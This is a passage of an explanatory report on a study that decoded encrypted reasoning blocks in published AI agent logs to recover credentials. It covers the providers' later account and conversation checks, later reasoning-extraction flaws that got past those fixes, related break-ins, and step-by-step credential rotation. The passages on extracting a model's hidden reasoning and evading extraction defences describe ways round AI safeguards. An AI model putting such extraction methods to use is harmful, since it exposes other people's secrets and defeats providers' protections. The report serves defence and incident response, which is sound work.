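| A raw log attached to a public bug report | Yes, if the agent saw secrets | Anyone who can open the report can download the file |
| A raw log shared within a company or with a supplier | Yes, but to fewer people | Staff at either company can read the file, and so can anyone who breaks in |
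| A log stripped before anyone else received it | No | No encrypted reasoning is left to decode |
| A screenshot or copied chat text | No | Neither normally contains a complete block |

The "no" answers apply only to hidden reasoning. A password can still appear in a screenshot, or in a tool result in a log stripped of its encrypted reasoning.

The risk of sharing a log inside a company is easy to overlook. A colleague helping to debug an agent may not be allowed to open the production database, yet the log could contain its password. Panfilov and colleagues list shared repositories and collaborative workspaces among the places where raw logs are a risk, even after someone has cleaned the readable text.

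The researchers informed the providers and the platforms that host datasets, but they do not describe contacting the individual developers who published logs. A developer who has heard nothing could still own one of the 328 logs in which the researchers found something.

### How serious an exposure was

A developer's risk depends most on what the exposed credential gives access to. The researchers did not sort the 126 credentials from genuine user sessions by type of access, but the excerpts in their appendix show that it varies widely.

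In one excerpt, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote out a database's user name, password and public internet address. A stranger could have logged in with these if the password worked and the server accepted outside connections. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated an access token and wrote that it was valid, but the token was for a server with a private address, so an outsider would first have had to get into the user's network. Claude Opus 4.6 copied an API key and an authorisation code from a script that sends requests to a job site. Both were already public if the site sends that script to every visitor's browser, which is common.

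The most dangerous credentials to leak let a stranger read many people's records or change software that other people install. Cloud keys and private keys for servers can be equally dangerous, depending on their permissions. A leaked key for a paid service, such as a model provider's API, more often leads to an unexpected bill, although some of these keys also give access to stored files. File paths and account numbers are the least serious to leak.

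A credential also has to work. Many access tokens expire within hours or days, whereas a database password typically works until someone changes it.

The longer a log was public, the more people could have copied it. The dates also matter, because few people would have had any reason to collect encrypted blocks for the secrets in them before Green's post of 29 May 2026. Taking a log down does not remove copies that others already have. The security company NSFOCUS, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, warns that logs shared before the fixes may still be decodable.

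Harm to other people is harder to undo. The salon in the appendix can change its passwords, but that won't undo the exposure of its customers' names and purchases. Panfilov and colleagues also warn of compliance risks for companies whose production services keep such logs.

Two invented cases show how these factors combine:

| | Spent test key | Production database password |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | An empty test account | Customer records, which a stranger could copy, change or delete |
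| Whether it still works | No, the developer revoked it | Yes, until someone changes it |
| Effect of a long time in public | None | More people may have a copy |
| Other people affected | None | Every customer in the database |

The August scan would have counted each of these as one credential, because the labelling model classified values only by their form. A developer who finds the test key in an old log has lost nothing, but one who finds the database password has a possible data breach to investigate, even if the log was public for only an afternoon.

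### Whether anyone has stolen secrets from reasoning blocks

Panfilov and colleagues give no example of a criminal reading the blocks. This is only weak evidence that none has, because they did not set out to find one and their study stops in August.

A theft of this kind would leave few traces. The publisher normally can't see who downloaded a public file, and the thief decodes the reasoning in their own account with the provider, so nothing unusual appears in the victim's account. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a provider watching its most capable models for attempts to extract reasoning may never see one, since the victim has already generated and paid for the reasoning. Even if the provider searched its records, it might not be able to tell that a request contained someone else's reasoning, because the blocks apparently contained no user identifier to compare with the account.

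The victim can notice the theft only when the thief uses the credential. Even then, the login looks normal except for the address it comes from, and the victim still has to find out where the thief got the credential. Most of the credentials in the scan also appeared in the readable part of the log, and if one of those were misused, an investigator would have no reason to suspect the encrypted copy. The reasoning block would be an obvious place to look only for the 16 that did not appear in the readable part, and their owners would have to know that the block contained them.

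The cost of decoding the logs would not have deterred anyone. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 blocks of reasoning, each about 12,000 tokens long, would cost around $720, or about seven cents per block. At that price, decoding a log with the average 47 blocks would cost about $3.40. Most blocks are much shorter than 12,000 tokens, so the actual cost would probably be lower.

Still, large-scale theft seems unlikely. An ordinary text search would have found most of the same credentials for free, so a thief looking for passwords had little reason to start with the encrypted reasoning. The period between Green's post and the providers' countermeasures was also short. A few thefts from carefully chosen logs are quite possible, and outsiders might never learn of them.

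### Break-ins that used readable secrets

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, provides the clearest example of what can happen when an agent log contains a credential. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, describes a chain of thefts that began with a storage area for old agent logs. Cursor used it to share logs with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. The logs came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to use them for training.

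Fireworks exposed the access key to the storage, and an attacker used it to copy data. A few of the logs contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into several online tools that Cursor uses and reached archived source code, customer support emails and summaries of some agent conversations. The attacker also found credentials that users had sent to the support team.

On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users download add-ons. The copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. It tried to install an SSH backdoor, a hidden way to log in to a developer's machine remotely (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Cursor blocked the last attempt it observed, on 1 November.

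Cursor attributes the break-in to unredacted credentials and does not mention encrypted reasoning. The attacker apparently did not need to decode anything, so the incident is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw from the August study. It does show what can happen once a thief has a credential, however the thief got it.

Most of the logs dated from 2025, so at least one old credential probably still worked many months later. Cursor had shared the logs with only one supplier and never published them, but the supplier's mistake still exposed them. Cursor says that the copied logs came from fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Even so, it had to replace every credential in use on its internal systems and temporarily shut down some services.

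HD Moore, a security researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, discovered a second set of thefts by planting secrets in about two million prompts and watching for anyone using them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three break-ins at AI service providers, stolen prompts, and zero-data-retention settings that were ignored.

The planted secrets were canary tokens, which are fake credentials or links that alert their owner when somebody tries them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, the team used each secret in only one prompt, sent to one provider, so they could tell where each leak happened. Some of the secrets were keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, and others were server passwords, unique web addresses or references to private code repositories.

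In the largest theft, attackers took about 200 of the Amazon keys during a few short periods in late October. Moore planted one key on 21 October, and someone used it the next day and was still using it three weeks later. The three companies learned of the break-ins only when Moore told them in November. Faisal also describes a Chinese AI laboratory that opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the requests that asked it not to collect or keep data.

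OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many model hosts, responded on 22 November. It removed three hosts and stopped listing 125 of its connections as suitable for zero data retention, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos*. OpenRouter said that nobody had compromised its own systems.

Moore's team put the secrets in readable prompts and did not test published logs or encrypted blocks. The attackers were already inside the hosting companies, so the one-day delay doesn't show how quickly a stranger would find a key on GitHub. The experiment still matters to people who have published logs, because a host could leak a password from an agent's requests. If that password also appears in a published log, a developer who discovers it was misused can't safely conclude that the log was the cause.

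Moore's approach could also have answered the question about reasoning blocks. A researcher could have published a log with a unique key in one reasoning block and nowhere else, then waited for someone to try the key. The August study doesn't include this test.

There is weaker evidence of a similar problem in Hermes, agent software from Nous Research. Foma (2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, describes a public notice that the software's profile exports included files saved after failed requests. These files contained the full request, including its readable access token. The export function left out settings files and session transcripts, but its developers had overlooked the error files. The post reports seven such files on the agent's own installation and no theft. Because an AI agent wrote the post, it is better treated as a lead than as confirmation.

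### How much weight to give the rare bad case

The labelling found nothing sensitive in the reasoning of most logs in the August scan, so their publishers had little reason to worry. The flaw newly exposed a credential only when the readable text did not already contain it. If each of the 16 hidden credentials was in a different log, about one log in 420 contained one.

That figure understates the risk for someone who cleaned a log carefully. If every publisher had done the same, it would have been about one log in 53, on the same assumption. Both figures are also lowered by benchmark runs, which are included in the total number of logs but not among these credentials. The encryption flaw therefore added the most risk for people who cleaned the visible history most carefully, even if their overall exposure was smaller.

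The Cursor incident is the best argument against relying on averages, because credentials from a tiny fraction of customers led to a break-in that put up to 5,000 other users at risk. But it was an unusually bad outcome at a company with valuable systems, and a student whose log contains a key to an empty account faces no comparable risk. One incident also can't be used to estimate how many leaked credentials go unused, since companies seldom report those cases.

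Even so, if an agent read the password to a live customer database, the low average doesn't justify keeping that password.

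## Did the providers' fixes protect logs that were already public?

The fixes protected those logs only partly. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer repeat their attacks on the providers' own services, so a stranger with an old log now faces obstacles that did not exist in early July. But the blocks in that log have not changed, and the strongest new checks cover only blocks from recent models. A provider can make old blocks permanently unreadable by retiring the keys that encrypted them. Anthropic's documentation suggests the company has not done this, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Google has.

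### What the providers changed

Panfilov and colleagues attribute the failure of their later attempts to mitigations the providers introduced after the disclosure. In the Snyk summary, they write that stricter checks on blocks have largely solved the problem. Their example is adding a hash, a short fingerprint of the session, so that a block works only in the conversation and with the model it came from. They don't name the provider that does this.

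According to the security company Xint, OpenAI's August change stopped users from passing one model's reasoning to another. Mascellino (2026) reported on Xint's research in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

Anthropic has documented its changes in more detail. It introduced them model by model, according to its support article and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

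| Model that produced the block | Release date | Tied to an account? | Tied to the earlier conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and older models | July 2026 or earlier | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | No | For accounts opened since 31 August |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No | For accounts opened since 31 August |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | For accounts opened since 31 August |
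| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | For accounts opened since 31 August |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | For all accounts |

The account check is the fix that people who publish logs need most. If a stranger submits a block tied to someone else's account, the server drops the block and the model answers without it.

The conversation check gives less protection to logs that were already public. Panfilov and colleagues point out that tying a block to the conversation before it does not stop someone who has the entire session, and a published log often contains most of it. Where the check applies, it may protect a cleaned log better than an untouched one, because the edited text no longer matches the original conversation.

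Anthropic's main purpose was to prevent distillation. It began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Anthropic also gives a privacy reason for the account check, saying that it helps protect the reasoning in shared or leaked transcripts. In May, the company had told Green that it saw no security implications in the reuse of blocks.

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This reduction in bulk copying is a poor measure of the risk to a published password, because a thief may need only one reasoning text, far fewer than a distiller needs to train a model.

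### Why the new checks miss old blocks

A provider ties a block of encrypted reasoning to an account when it encrypts the block, and can't add an account number later to a block in somebody else's copy of a log. When an old block without an account number arrives, the server can't check whether it belongs to the account making the request, so it has to accept or refuse the block without knowing.

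Anthropic appears to accept such blocks. When it announced the account check for Claude Sonnet 5.5, it added, "Blocks from earlier models aren't affected." Its documentation, as of early December, states that every Claude model reads blocks from Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three families. The Claude excerpts in the August study came from models in this group. Newer models can still read an old model's blocks after Anthropic withdraws that model from service.

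There is a narrow exception for requests to several newer models, where the server can leave out a block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. Anthropic can therefore apparently tell which account produced at least some blocks, and might be able to extend the account check to more of them. The documentation does not make clear whether the blocks Anthropic can trace include any from before the fixes.

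If older blocks still work, something else must have stopped the attacks on Claude. Most likely, Anthropic got better at blocking requests that try to extract reasoning. Anthropic mentions improved classifiers (programs that detect suspected distillation) and limits on moving reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones. By 24 September, its release notes also listed "reasoning_extraction" as a category of refused request.

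Defences that check requests for extraction attempts also help protect old logs, because they work regardless of the encrypted block's age. But they may miss a new extraction method that doesn't resemble earlier ones. The table below compares the main options, most of which Panfilov and colleagues propose in some form.

| Measure | Effect on a block that is already public | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
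| Add an account number to new blocks | None, if the server still accepts blocks without one | Old logs stay as they were |
| Reject blocks that came from a different model | Some protection, if the old block names its model | The original model can still read the block |
| Refuse requests that try to extract reasoning | Some protection | A new method may get past the defence |
| Refuse particular blocks known to be public | Lasting protection for those blocks | The provider has to find each block |
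| Retire the old keys | Lasting protection for every old block | Old sessions lose their earlier reasoning |

### What retiring the old keys would involve

Retiring the old keys is the only option in the table that would reliably cover every old block, including those in copies that nobody knows about. In their appendix, Panfilov and colleagues call it the only retroactive remedy, which is slightly too strong because they also suggest that providers could track and revoke individual blocks.

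A block's header can include the ID of the key used to encrypt it. The researchers propose that each provider replace every key it used before the fixes and refuse any block encrypted with a retired key. This would make all published copies unreadable at once, without the provider or the publisher having to find them.

Replacing the encryption key protects published logs only if the provider also refuses blocks encrypted with the old key. If a provider keeps the old key so that customers can resume their sessions, old blocks remain as readable as before.

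The drawback affects customers with unfinished work. If someone paused a long agent task in June and resumed it in the autumn, the agent would no longer have the reasoning behind its earlier steps. The researchers say this makes it impossible to continue old sessions legitimately.

The disruption might be smaller at Anthropic, whose servers already drop blocks that a model or account can't use and continue the session without them. Anthropic warns that the next response may then be slower and use more tokens. If it treated blocks encrypted with retired keys the same way, most old sessions could probably continue, though less well.

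Panfilov and colleagues recommend a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks. During this period, customers could submit their stored sessions and receive new blocks tied to their accounts. Afterwards, the server would reject all old blocks.

Accepting old blocks for a limited period is reasonable for a company with thousands of paused tasks, but it delays protection for people whose logs are public. Until the period ends, the server accepts an old block from a stranger as well as from its owner. The researchers don't suggest a length. A 90-day period starting on 10 August, for example, would have left old blocks usable until 8 November.

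Reissuing blocks also requires the provider to confirm that the customer owns the session. An old block contains no account number, so the provider would have to rely on other records, and it may have none for customers whose data it promised not to store. If the check were weak, someone who had downloaded a public log could get a working copy of its blocks.

### Whether any provider has retired its keys

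Anthropic has apparently not retired its old keys. It announced no such change in its release notes from July to 9 November, and its documentation describes older models' blocks as still readable.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the documentation distinguishes blocks by model, not by date. Anthropic could have changed keys in August and now refuse Claude Opus 4.8 blocks produced before the change while accepting later ones. But that would have disrupted customers' saved sessions, and it would be odd for detailed release notes to omit it.

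There is less evidence about OpenAI and Google. Panfilov and colleagues do not report that either company retired its keys. Xint says OpenAI's August change affected which models could use a block, but doesn't mention old keys. Poixe warns its customers about a mismatch error, which suggests that OpenAI now checks the organisation behind some blocks. The error doesn't show what happens to blocks created before the fixes.

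### Can a stranger still read an old log?

NSFOCUS warns that logs shared before the fixes may still be decodable, and the researchers report that their attacks stopped working. These claims can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

The researchers' failed attempts to repeat their attacks are good evidence that the published method no longer worked on the providers' own services, but weaker evidence that it no longer worked on old logs. The paper's statement on reproducibility refers to the test on programming contest problems, for which the researchers had generated the blocks themselves. If they repeated that test with fresh blocks, the failure may show only that new blocks had better protection. Panfilov and colleagues also write more generally that they could not repeat the attacks, but they do not describe a second attempt on the 6,708 public logs.

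The NSFOCUS warning fits what is known about the blocks. The provider can decrypt an old block for as long as it keeps the key, so another flaw could expose the text again. But this isn't evidence that anyone has decoded a stranger's old log since August.

Two later findings show that the first fixes left gaps. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that they extracted full hidden reasoning from a Claude model and a GPT model through a cloud platform that the fixes had not yet reached. In October, Xint disclosed a separate flaw it had used to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

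The date of the first finding matters because experiments run before the fixes could not have tested them. Javaheri and colleagues do not give exact dates, but they write that Google had already patched Gemini when they ran the experiments. The earlier method still worked on Gemini in early July, so the experiments took place between then and the paper's release in September. They told the companies before submitting the paper, in which they describe the platform as still unpatched.

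Their result doesn't contradict the August paper, because several companies can offer the same model, and a fix at one may not reach the others at the same time.

The flaw that Xint found in August stayed open for at least seven more weeks, until OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, according to the dates Mascellino reports. OpenAI paid Xint a $6,000 reward but did not publicly describe the fix.

Both teams extracted only reasoning they had generated themselves, so they didn't show that the extraction would have worked on an encrypted block from someone else's account.

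The providers' fixes may not protect logs that were already public. Someone who saved encrypted reasoning blocks in June can keep them and try again whenever a new flaw appears. Each fix stops one method, but the saved blocks may remain useful until the provider refuses to accept them at all.

Someone who has only the published method probably can't read the encrypted reasoning in an old log today. That is some reassurance for a developer whose log contains nothing more sensitive than file paths. If the log contains a password that still works, the owner should replace the password, because this protection is too uncertain to rely on.

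### Why the model itself remains a weak point

Even with better encryption, the server still has to show a model its own earlier reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues describe encrypted reasoning as never more than "semi-hidden". Anyone whose encrypted blocks the server accepts may be able to extract the reasoning in them, unless the model resists every attempt to make it reveal the text. The researchers recommend training models to refuse such requests, but list this as future work.

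This limit matters less for a public log once an account check applies, because a block that a stranger submits never reaches the model. It matters more inside organisations. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so the check does not stop one employee from submitting a block from another employee's log. It also would not stop an outsider who had stolen one of the organisation's API keys.

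Providers could keep encrypted reasoning out of future logs by storing it on their own servers or deleting it after each turn. Neither change would remove it from logs that developers have already saved.

The researchers also suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that more people could check how the models behave. If a provider applied this to existing blocks, it would expose the reasoning in every old log from those models, including the logs these developers published. Limiting the change to new sessions would avoid that.

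### What no fix can undo

Anyone who decoded a log before the fixes can keep the text, even if the provider later destroys every old key. The August researchers deleted the secrets they recovered, but other people who decoded logs may have kept what they found.

The researchers were not the only people able to extract reasoning, though nobody knows how many others could. Panfilov and colleagues write in the Snyk summary that many others shared reports of similar techniques after the research was published. Anthropic describes one way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning as common in large-scale distillation campaigns.

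Neither source describes distillers searching strangers' logs for passwords. But a distiller who decoded published logs in bulk, as a cheap source of training data, would have unintentionally collected any credentials in them, and those credentials would work until their owners revoked them.

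## What were developers advised to do, and how are exposed credentials replaced?

A developer whose public log may contain a working credential should replace the credential before dealing with the log. Much of the early advice about the August study was about cleaning future logs, and only some of it covered credentials in logs that were already public.

### What the published advice covered

In a closing comment on 17 August, ASCII.jp advised anyone who had published logs containing encrypted reasoning to check them for API keys and passwords, and to change the credentials if necessary. It gave no advice about deleting the logs. Someone who followed this advice by searching the readable text could find nothing, leave their credentials unchanged and still be exposed.

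Panfilov and colleagues recommend stripping all reasoning blocks before release if the agent had access to anything secret or private. This advice and their warning about raw logs in shared workspaces help with future logs. They promise guidance in the introduction for users who may already be exposed, but they do not mention replacing credentials in their recommendations on data sharing. The only keys they recommend rotating are the providers' own encryption keys.

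In the Snyk summary, Panfilov and colleagues go further and advise treating a shared log as a possible disclosure of everything the model reasoned over, and treating sensitive information in the reasoning "as breached". They don't say to replace breached passwords, which a security engineer would do without being told but a student who had published a few logs might not. The warning also covers logs that someone only kept. That seems overcautious for a log that never left the developer's own machine, since a thief who can read the log there can usually read the settings file too.

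On Qiita, jqit_suwa gives one command to count reasoning blocks and another to check whether git is tracking any log files. jqit_suwa describes stripping the blocks before publication as the measure available to users. This does not help developers who have already published their logs on GitHub.

The security vendor Security Arsenal advises every engineering team that builds on reasoning models to "Rotate, scrub, and hunt", in that order. That audience is too broad, because a stranger can't decode a block without a copy of it. The order is mostly right, but the hunt, meaning the search for signs of misuse, should start before the clean-up is finished, because many services delete their access records after a few months.

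### Why the credential comes before the log

Deleting a log removes only that copy of a key. The key still works, so anyone who has already copied it can use it until the owner revokes it.

Braintrust, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, had a bug in its code for recording Claude agents that could save API keys in the traces. It told customers to rotate the affected keys even if they planned to delete the traces, because deleting a trace doesn't invalidate a key that someone may already have seen. Those customers could run a query to find which traces contained a key, but developers who published encrypted reasoning blocks can't search them for keys in this way.

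GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, recommends in its guide *Leaks remediation* that developers revoke a leaked secret before cleaning the repository's history and inspecting access records. The guide warns that taking down the repository is not enough by itself, and estimates that revoking a secret takes about three minutes. Updating everything that uses the secret can take much longer.

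Replacing a credential also protects against other leaks, such as a copy in the readable text, and it works without help from the AI provider.

Deleting a log hastily can do harm, because the log is the best record of what the agent read. GitHub reports that while its security team was clearing old secrets from its own code, colleagues asked whether they could delete unused repositories. The answer was generally no, because the audit trail would disappear too. A developer should save a private copy of the log and note when it became public. The developer can then make the repository private immediately, but that alone doesn't fix the exposure.

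### Finding the logs and listing the credentials

jqit_suwa's command for finding tracked log files is `git ls-files | grep '\.jsonl$'`. It lists only the files that git is tracking now, so it misses a log that somebody committed in May and removed in June. The following command also lists past commits that added, changed or deleted such a file, on any branch in the local copy:

```
git log --all --oneline -- '*.jsonl'
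```

Both commands miss logs saved under another file type, attached to bug reports, uploaded to Hugging Face or sent to a supplier, so the developer has to look for those separately. The list should include any copy that contains a long string in one of the encrypted fields.

Next, the developer should list every credential the agent could have read in those sessions. The tool calls in the visible history show which files it opened and which commands it ran. The list should also include any credentials typed into the chat or contained in notes the agent loaded from earlier sessions. Settings files change, so the developer should check the version from the day of the session. If the published log has been cleaned, the original on the developer's disk is a better record.

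A credential can come off the list if the full original log shows that its value never appeared in a prompt, a file or a command's output, because the model probably never received it. This can happen when a command refers to a password by the name of a setting and the program fills in the value. Error messages need careful checking, because some programs print the whole database address, which can include the password, when a connection fails.

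The list should give each credential's name and purpose but not its value. GitHub's team had to avoid opening issues or pushing commits that contained the secrets they were trying to remove. Asking an agent to replace the credentials carries a similar risk, because the new ones could end up in a new log.

### Whether to revoke or replace first

Official guidance differs on whether to revoke an exposed credential immediately. GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* calls revocation the most immediate action for an exposed or exploited credential. But when GitHub added a button for reporting leaked tokens, its *Secret scanning* (2024) suggested considering rotation first so that automated jobs would not break. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* also tells readers not to revoke anything until they know what will stop working.

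How quickly to revoke an exposed credential depends on whether anyone is misusing it. If a log has been public for six months and the access records look normal, another hour of exposure adds little risk, so the developer can issue a replacement, switch everything over to it and then revoke the old credential. If the records show a stranger logging in, the developer should revoke the credential immediately and accept the outage. A developer who can't tell should lean towards revoking it immediately when it gives access to other people's data.

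### How the steps differ by type of credential

Issuing a new credential does not always disable the old one. Changing a password usually disables the old password, but an old API key or private key can keep working for years after a new one is issued.

| Credential | How to disable the old one | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Delete it in the service's settings | A copy in a scheduled job that runs once a month |
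| Password | Change it, and sign out all open sessions | Other accounts with the same password |
| Access token | Revoke it, unless it has already expired | A longer-lived refresh token that can obtain new access tokens |
| Private key for server login | Remove the matching public key from every server | Servers that nobody remembers adding it to |
| Database address | Change the password in it, or block that database user | Connections that were already open |

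The database server's address can stay the same, but limiting which computers may connect to it makes a stolen password much less useful.

For private keys, NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine credentials, recommends checking each server's `authorized_keys` file, which lists the public keys the server accepts. It also recommends checking whether the same key opens other systems. Creating a new key pair does not remove the old entry from that file. Nobody can revoke the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

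According to GitHub, access tokens that start with `ghu_` expire after eight hours, while those that start with `ghp_` are long-lived and must be revoked manually. A `ghu_` token in a log from June is therefore very unlikely to still pose a risk.

GitHub also lets anyone revoke several types of token by submitting the token itself, without logging in. It records the revocation in the owner's security log and can't reactivate the token (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *Revocation*, the owner receives a notification, and people can also revoke tokens from an old account they can no longer open. Someone who finds one of these tokens in a stranger's log can therefore disable it without knowing whose it is.

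A user of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can have two access keys at once, so they can switch to a new key without an outage. They can also deactivate the old key before deleting it, and reactivate it if something important stops working. AWS's *Secure access keys* advises deleting the previous key after an update if there is a risk of compromise, so the old key should stay deactivated only briefly before it is deleted.

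AWS itself looks for publicly exposed keys. When it finds one, it restricts what the key can do, opens a support case and emails the owner, but leaves the key partly working so that the customer's services keep running. Not receiving such a warning is little evidence that a key in an encrypted block is safe. AWS also acknowledges that scanning tools can't detect keys outside the places they scan.

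### When replaced credentials still worked

In 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole credentials from the automated systems that many companies use to build and test software. *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked* (Cardiet, 2026) describes one affected organisation that told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont it had rotated everything. After confirming that the organisation's disclosure policy allowed testing, Beaumont tried the stolen credentials and found that they still worked. Cardiet, who works for the security company Vectra AI, notes that this is one post about one unnamed organisation.

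Events are better documented at Aqua Security, where the chain of thefts began. Aqua makes Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. On 1 March, Aqua revoked the credentials it knew the attackers had, but missed at least one. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. Three days later, a service account that nobody had considered compromised was used on 43 repositories in another organisation. An automation token remained usable for about 20 days after the rotation, according to what the security company CloudSEK labelled its own reconstruction.

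CloudSEK also infers that a surviving credential might have given the attackers access to the newly issued ones. If so, replacing credentials one at a time could have exposed each new one. This is a good reason to replace them all in one session, starting with any that can access the place where the new ones will be stored.

Owners can easily repeat Beaumont's test on their own credentials. To test a GitHub token, GitHub's team sent a harmless request for the token owner's profile. A 200 reply meant the token still worked, and a 401 meant it was invalid or revoked. The team treated 403 and 429 as inconclusive because GitHub can return them when it has blocked or limited the request for another reason.

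The developer should also run the same test with the new credential. If both fail, the cause may be a typing error or a network problem, and the old credential may still work. A server-login test can make a disabled key appear to work, because the login program may quietly offer the new key instead, so the developer has to make it offer only the old one. Database servers sometimes accept local connections without a password, so it is safer to test from outside the server.

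### The invented developer replaces three credentials

In the invented session described earlier, an agent read a cloud key, a GitHub token and a database address that included the password. Suppose the developer published the log on 15 June 2026 and learns of the study on 1 December. The cloud key is for AWS, and the database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. GitHub's automation service stores the cloud key and the database address, and uses them whenever it publishes a new version of the website. Anyone with the GitHub token can change the instructions for that publishing job.

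1. **Save the evidence.** The developer copies the published log, notes the date, makes the repository private and downloads all available access records. An unfamiliar login at this stage would be a reason to revoke all three credentials at once.
2. **Replace the GitHub token.** The developer creates a token limited to one repository, gives it to the script that needs it and revokes the old one. The profile request should now return 401 for the old token and 200 for the new one.
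3. **Check the publishing job.** Before storing anything new there, the developer looks for unfamiliar changes to its instructions.
4. **Replace the cloud key.** The developer creates a second key, stores it with GitHub and publishes the website once to check that it works. The developer then deactivates the old key. AWS has a command, `aws sts get-caller-identity`, that reports which user a key belongs to, and it should now fail with the old key. If nothing else breaks, the developer deletes the key.
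5. **Replace the database password.** The developer creates a second database user with the same permissions, puts its details in the stored address and restarts the website. The developer then blocks the old user from logging in and closes its open connections, because neither a block nor a new password would end those. A login with the old address from another network should fail.
6. **Search the records for misuse.** The developer looks for any use of the three old credentials that the website and the developer's own work don't explain.

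The developer replaces the token first because a stranger who had it could change the publishing job to send out the stored secrets, including any new cloud key. The database password might be more valuable to a thief, but if the developer had replaced it first, the new password would have been stored in the same place, where the token could still be used to steal it.

All this might take an afternoon, or longer if other programs also used the cloud key. The developer might not discover those programs until they stopped working.

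### Searching for misuse

The search should go back to the day the log first left the developer's control, not just to 10 August, when the study came out. In the TeamPCP case, early coverage focused on the roughly 40 minutes on 24 March when malicious packages were available for download. The security company SOCRadar later examined the dates on 2,188 records of affected organisations and found that in 95% of them the attackers had collected data before that day, according to Cardiet. A company that searched only its records for 24 March could easily have missed the theft.

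Old records may no longer exist. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records account activity, keeps its standard event history for 90 days. On 1 December, the invented developer can see back only to 2 September, so the first 79 days after publication are missing unless the developer arranged for longer storage. The event history also omits most reads of stored files, which AWS records only if the customer has turned that on, so AWS recommends also reviewing any logs kept by the file storage service.

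*AWS leaked credentials*, an internal guide for engineers at the UK Ministry of Justice, describes filtering the CloudTrail history by the exposed key's ID. This is more useful than the "last used" date AWS shows for each key, because the website uses the key every day and that date will nearly always be from the website's own use.

For GitHub tokens, NHIMG recommends looking for unusual branch changes, access to stored secrets and newly published packages. A database may offer less evidence. grokdatum's *Secret exposed*, a personal wiki page, suggests checking PostgreSQL's current sessions and login history. The list of current sessions shows only who is connected at that moment, and PostgreSQL doesn't record successful logins by default.

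A thief who used a credential may also have created another way in that still works after the credential is replaced. GitHub's incident guide lists things to check for, such as unfamiliar automation files, newly installed apps and new deploy keys, which give access to a single repository. In a cloud account, the equivalents include new users and new access keys. Temporary credentials obtained with the old key can also keep working for some hours after that key is deleted.

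Records that show no misuse are reassuring only for the period and actions they cover. If the records show that a stranger read customers' data, the developer may have a legal duty to report it. EU law generally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Replacing everything or only the likely leaks

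GitHub's incident guide recommends rotating a credential if there is any chance it was exposed, even if it isn't certain that anyone compromised it. ASCII.jp's advice to do so "if necessary" leaves more room for judgement. GitHub's stricter rule suits published reasoning blocks better, because the publisher can only guess which credentials leaked.

Dealing with exposed credentials often takes less work than the number of scan results suggests. When GitHub first scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 apparent secrets. About 18,000 of them were in five repositories. All of those secrets were inactive, and many were fakes made for testing, so the team closed the alerts within days. The remaining 2,000 or so took most of the nine-month project, partly because it was hard to identify who owned each credential.

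A developer can start the same way, by testing which credentials still work and crossing off those that have expired or been revoked. If a credential works but nobody needs it, revoking it is enough. Deleting the key to an empty test account takes a few minutes, which is less time than deciding whether the key matters.

For the rest, replacement is worthwhile if the probability of misuse, *p*, times the harm it would do, *H*, is greater than the cost of replacement, *C*. This means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. If replacing a database password costs $100 of the developer's time and its misuse would do $200,000 of harm, replacement is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The probability may be lower than that for many logs, since nobody has reported a theft from reasoning blocks. But the evidence is too thin to be that confident about a particular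 log, and much of the harm would fall on the customers in the database, who had no say in the decision.

The answer can change when replacement is expensive, such as when a company has built a key into devices it has already sold or given the same key to hundreds of business customers. Cursor replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, but it knew that an intruder had been inside. A company that knows only that one log was public has less reason to replace everything, and can usually replace only the credentials that the agent could have read.

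If a credential is slow to replace, the company can reduce the risk in the meantime by removing unneeded permissions, restricting which network addresses may use the credential, or setting a low spending limit. These measures work best with a firm replacement date, because a temporary restriction can easily become permanent and leave the old key working.

Developers who are replacing an exposed key can also switch from long-lived keys to temporary credentials, which expire after a short period. AWS's *Securing access keys* recommends them to reduce the risk from accidental exposure. They take more work to set up than another key, but one that appears in a future log will probably have expired before anyone finds it.

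## How far can a published log be taken back?

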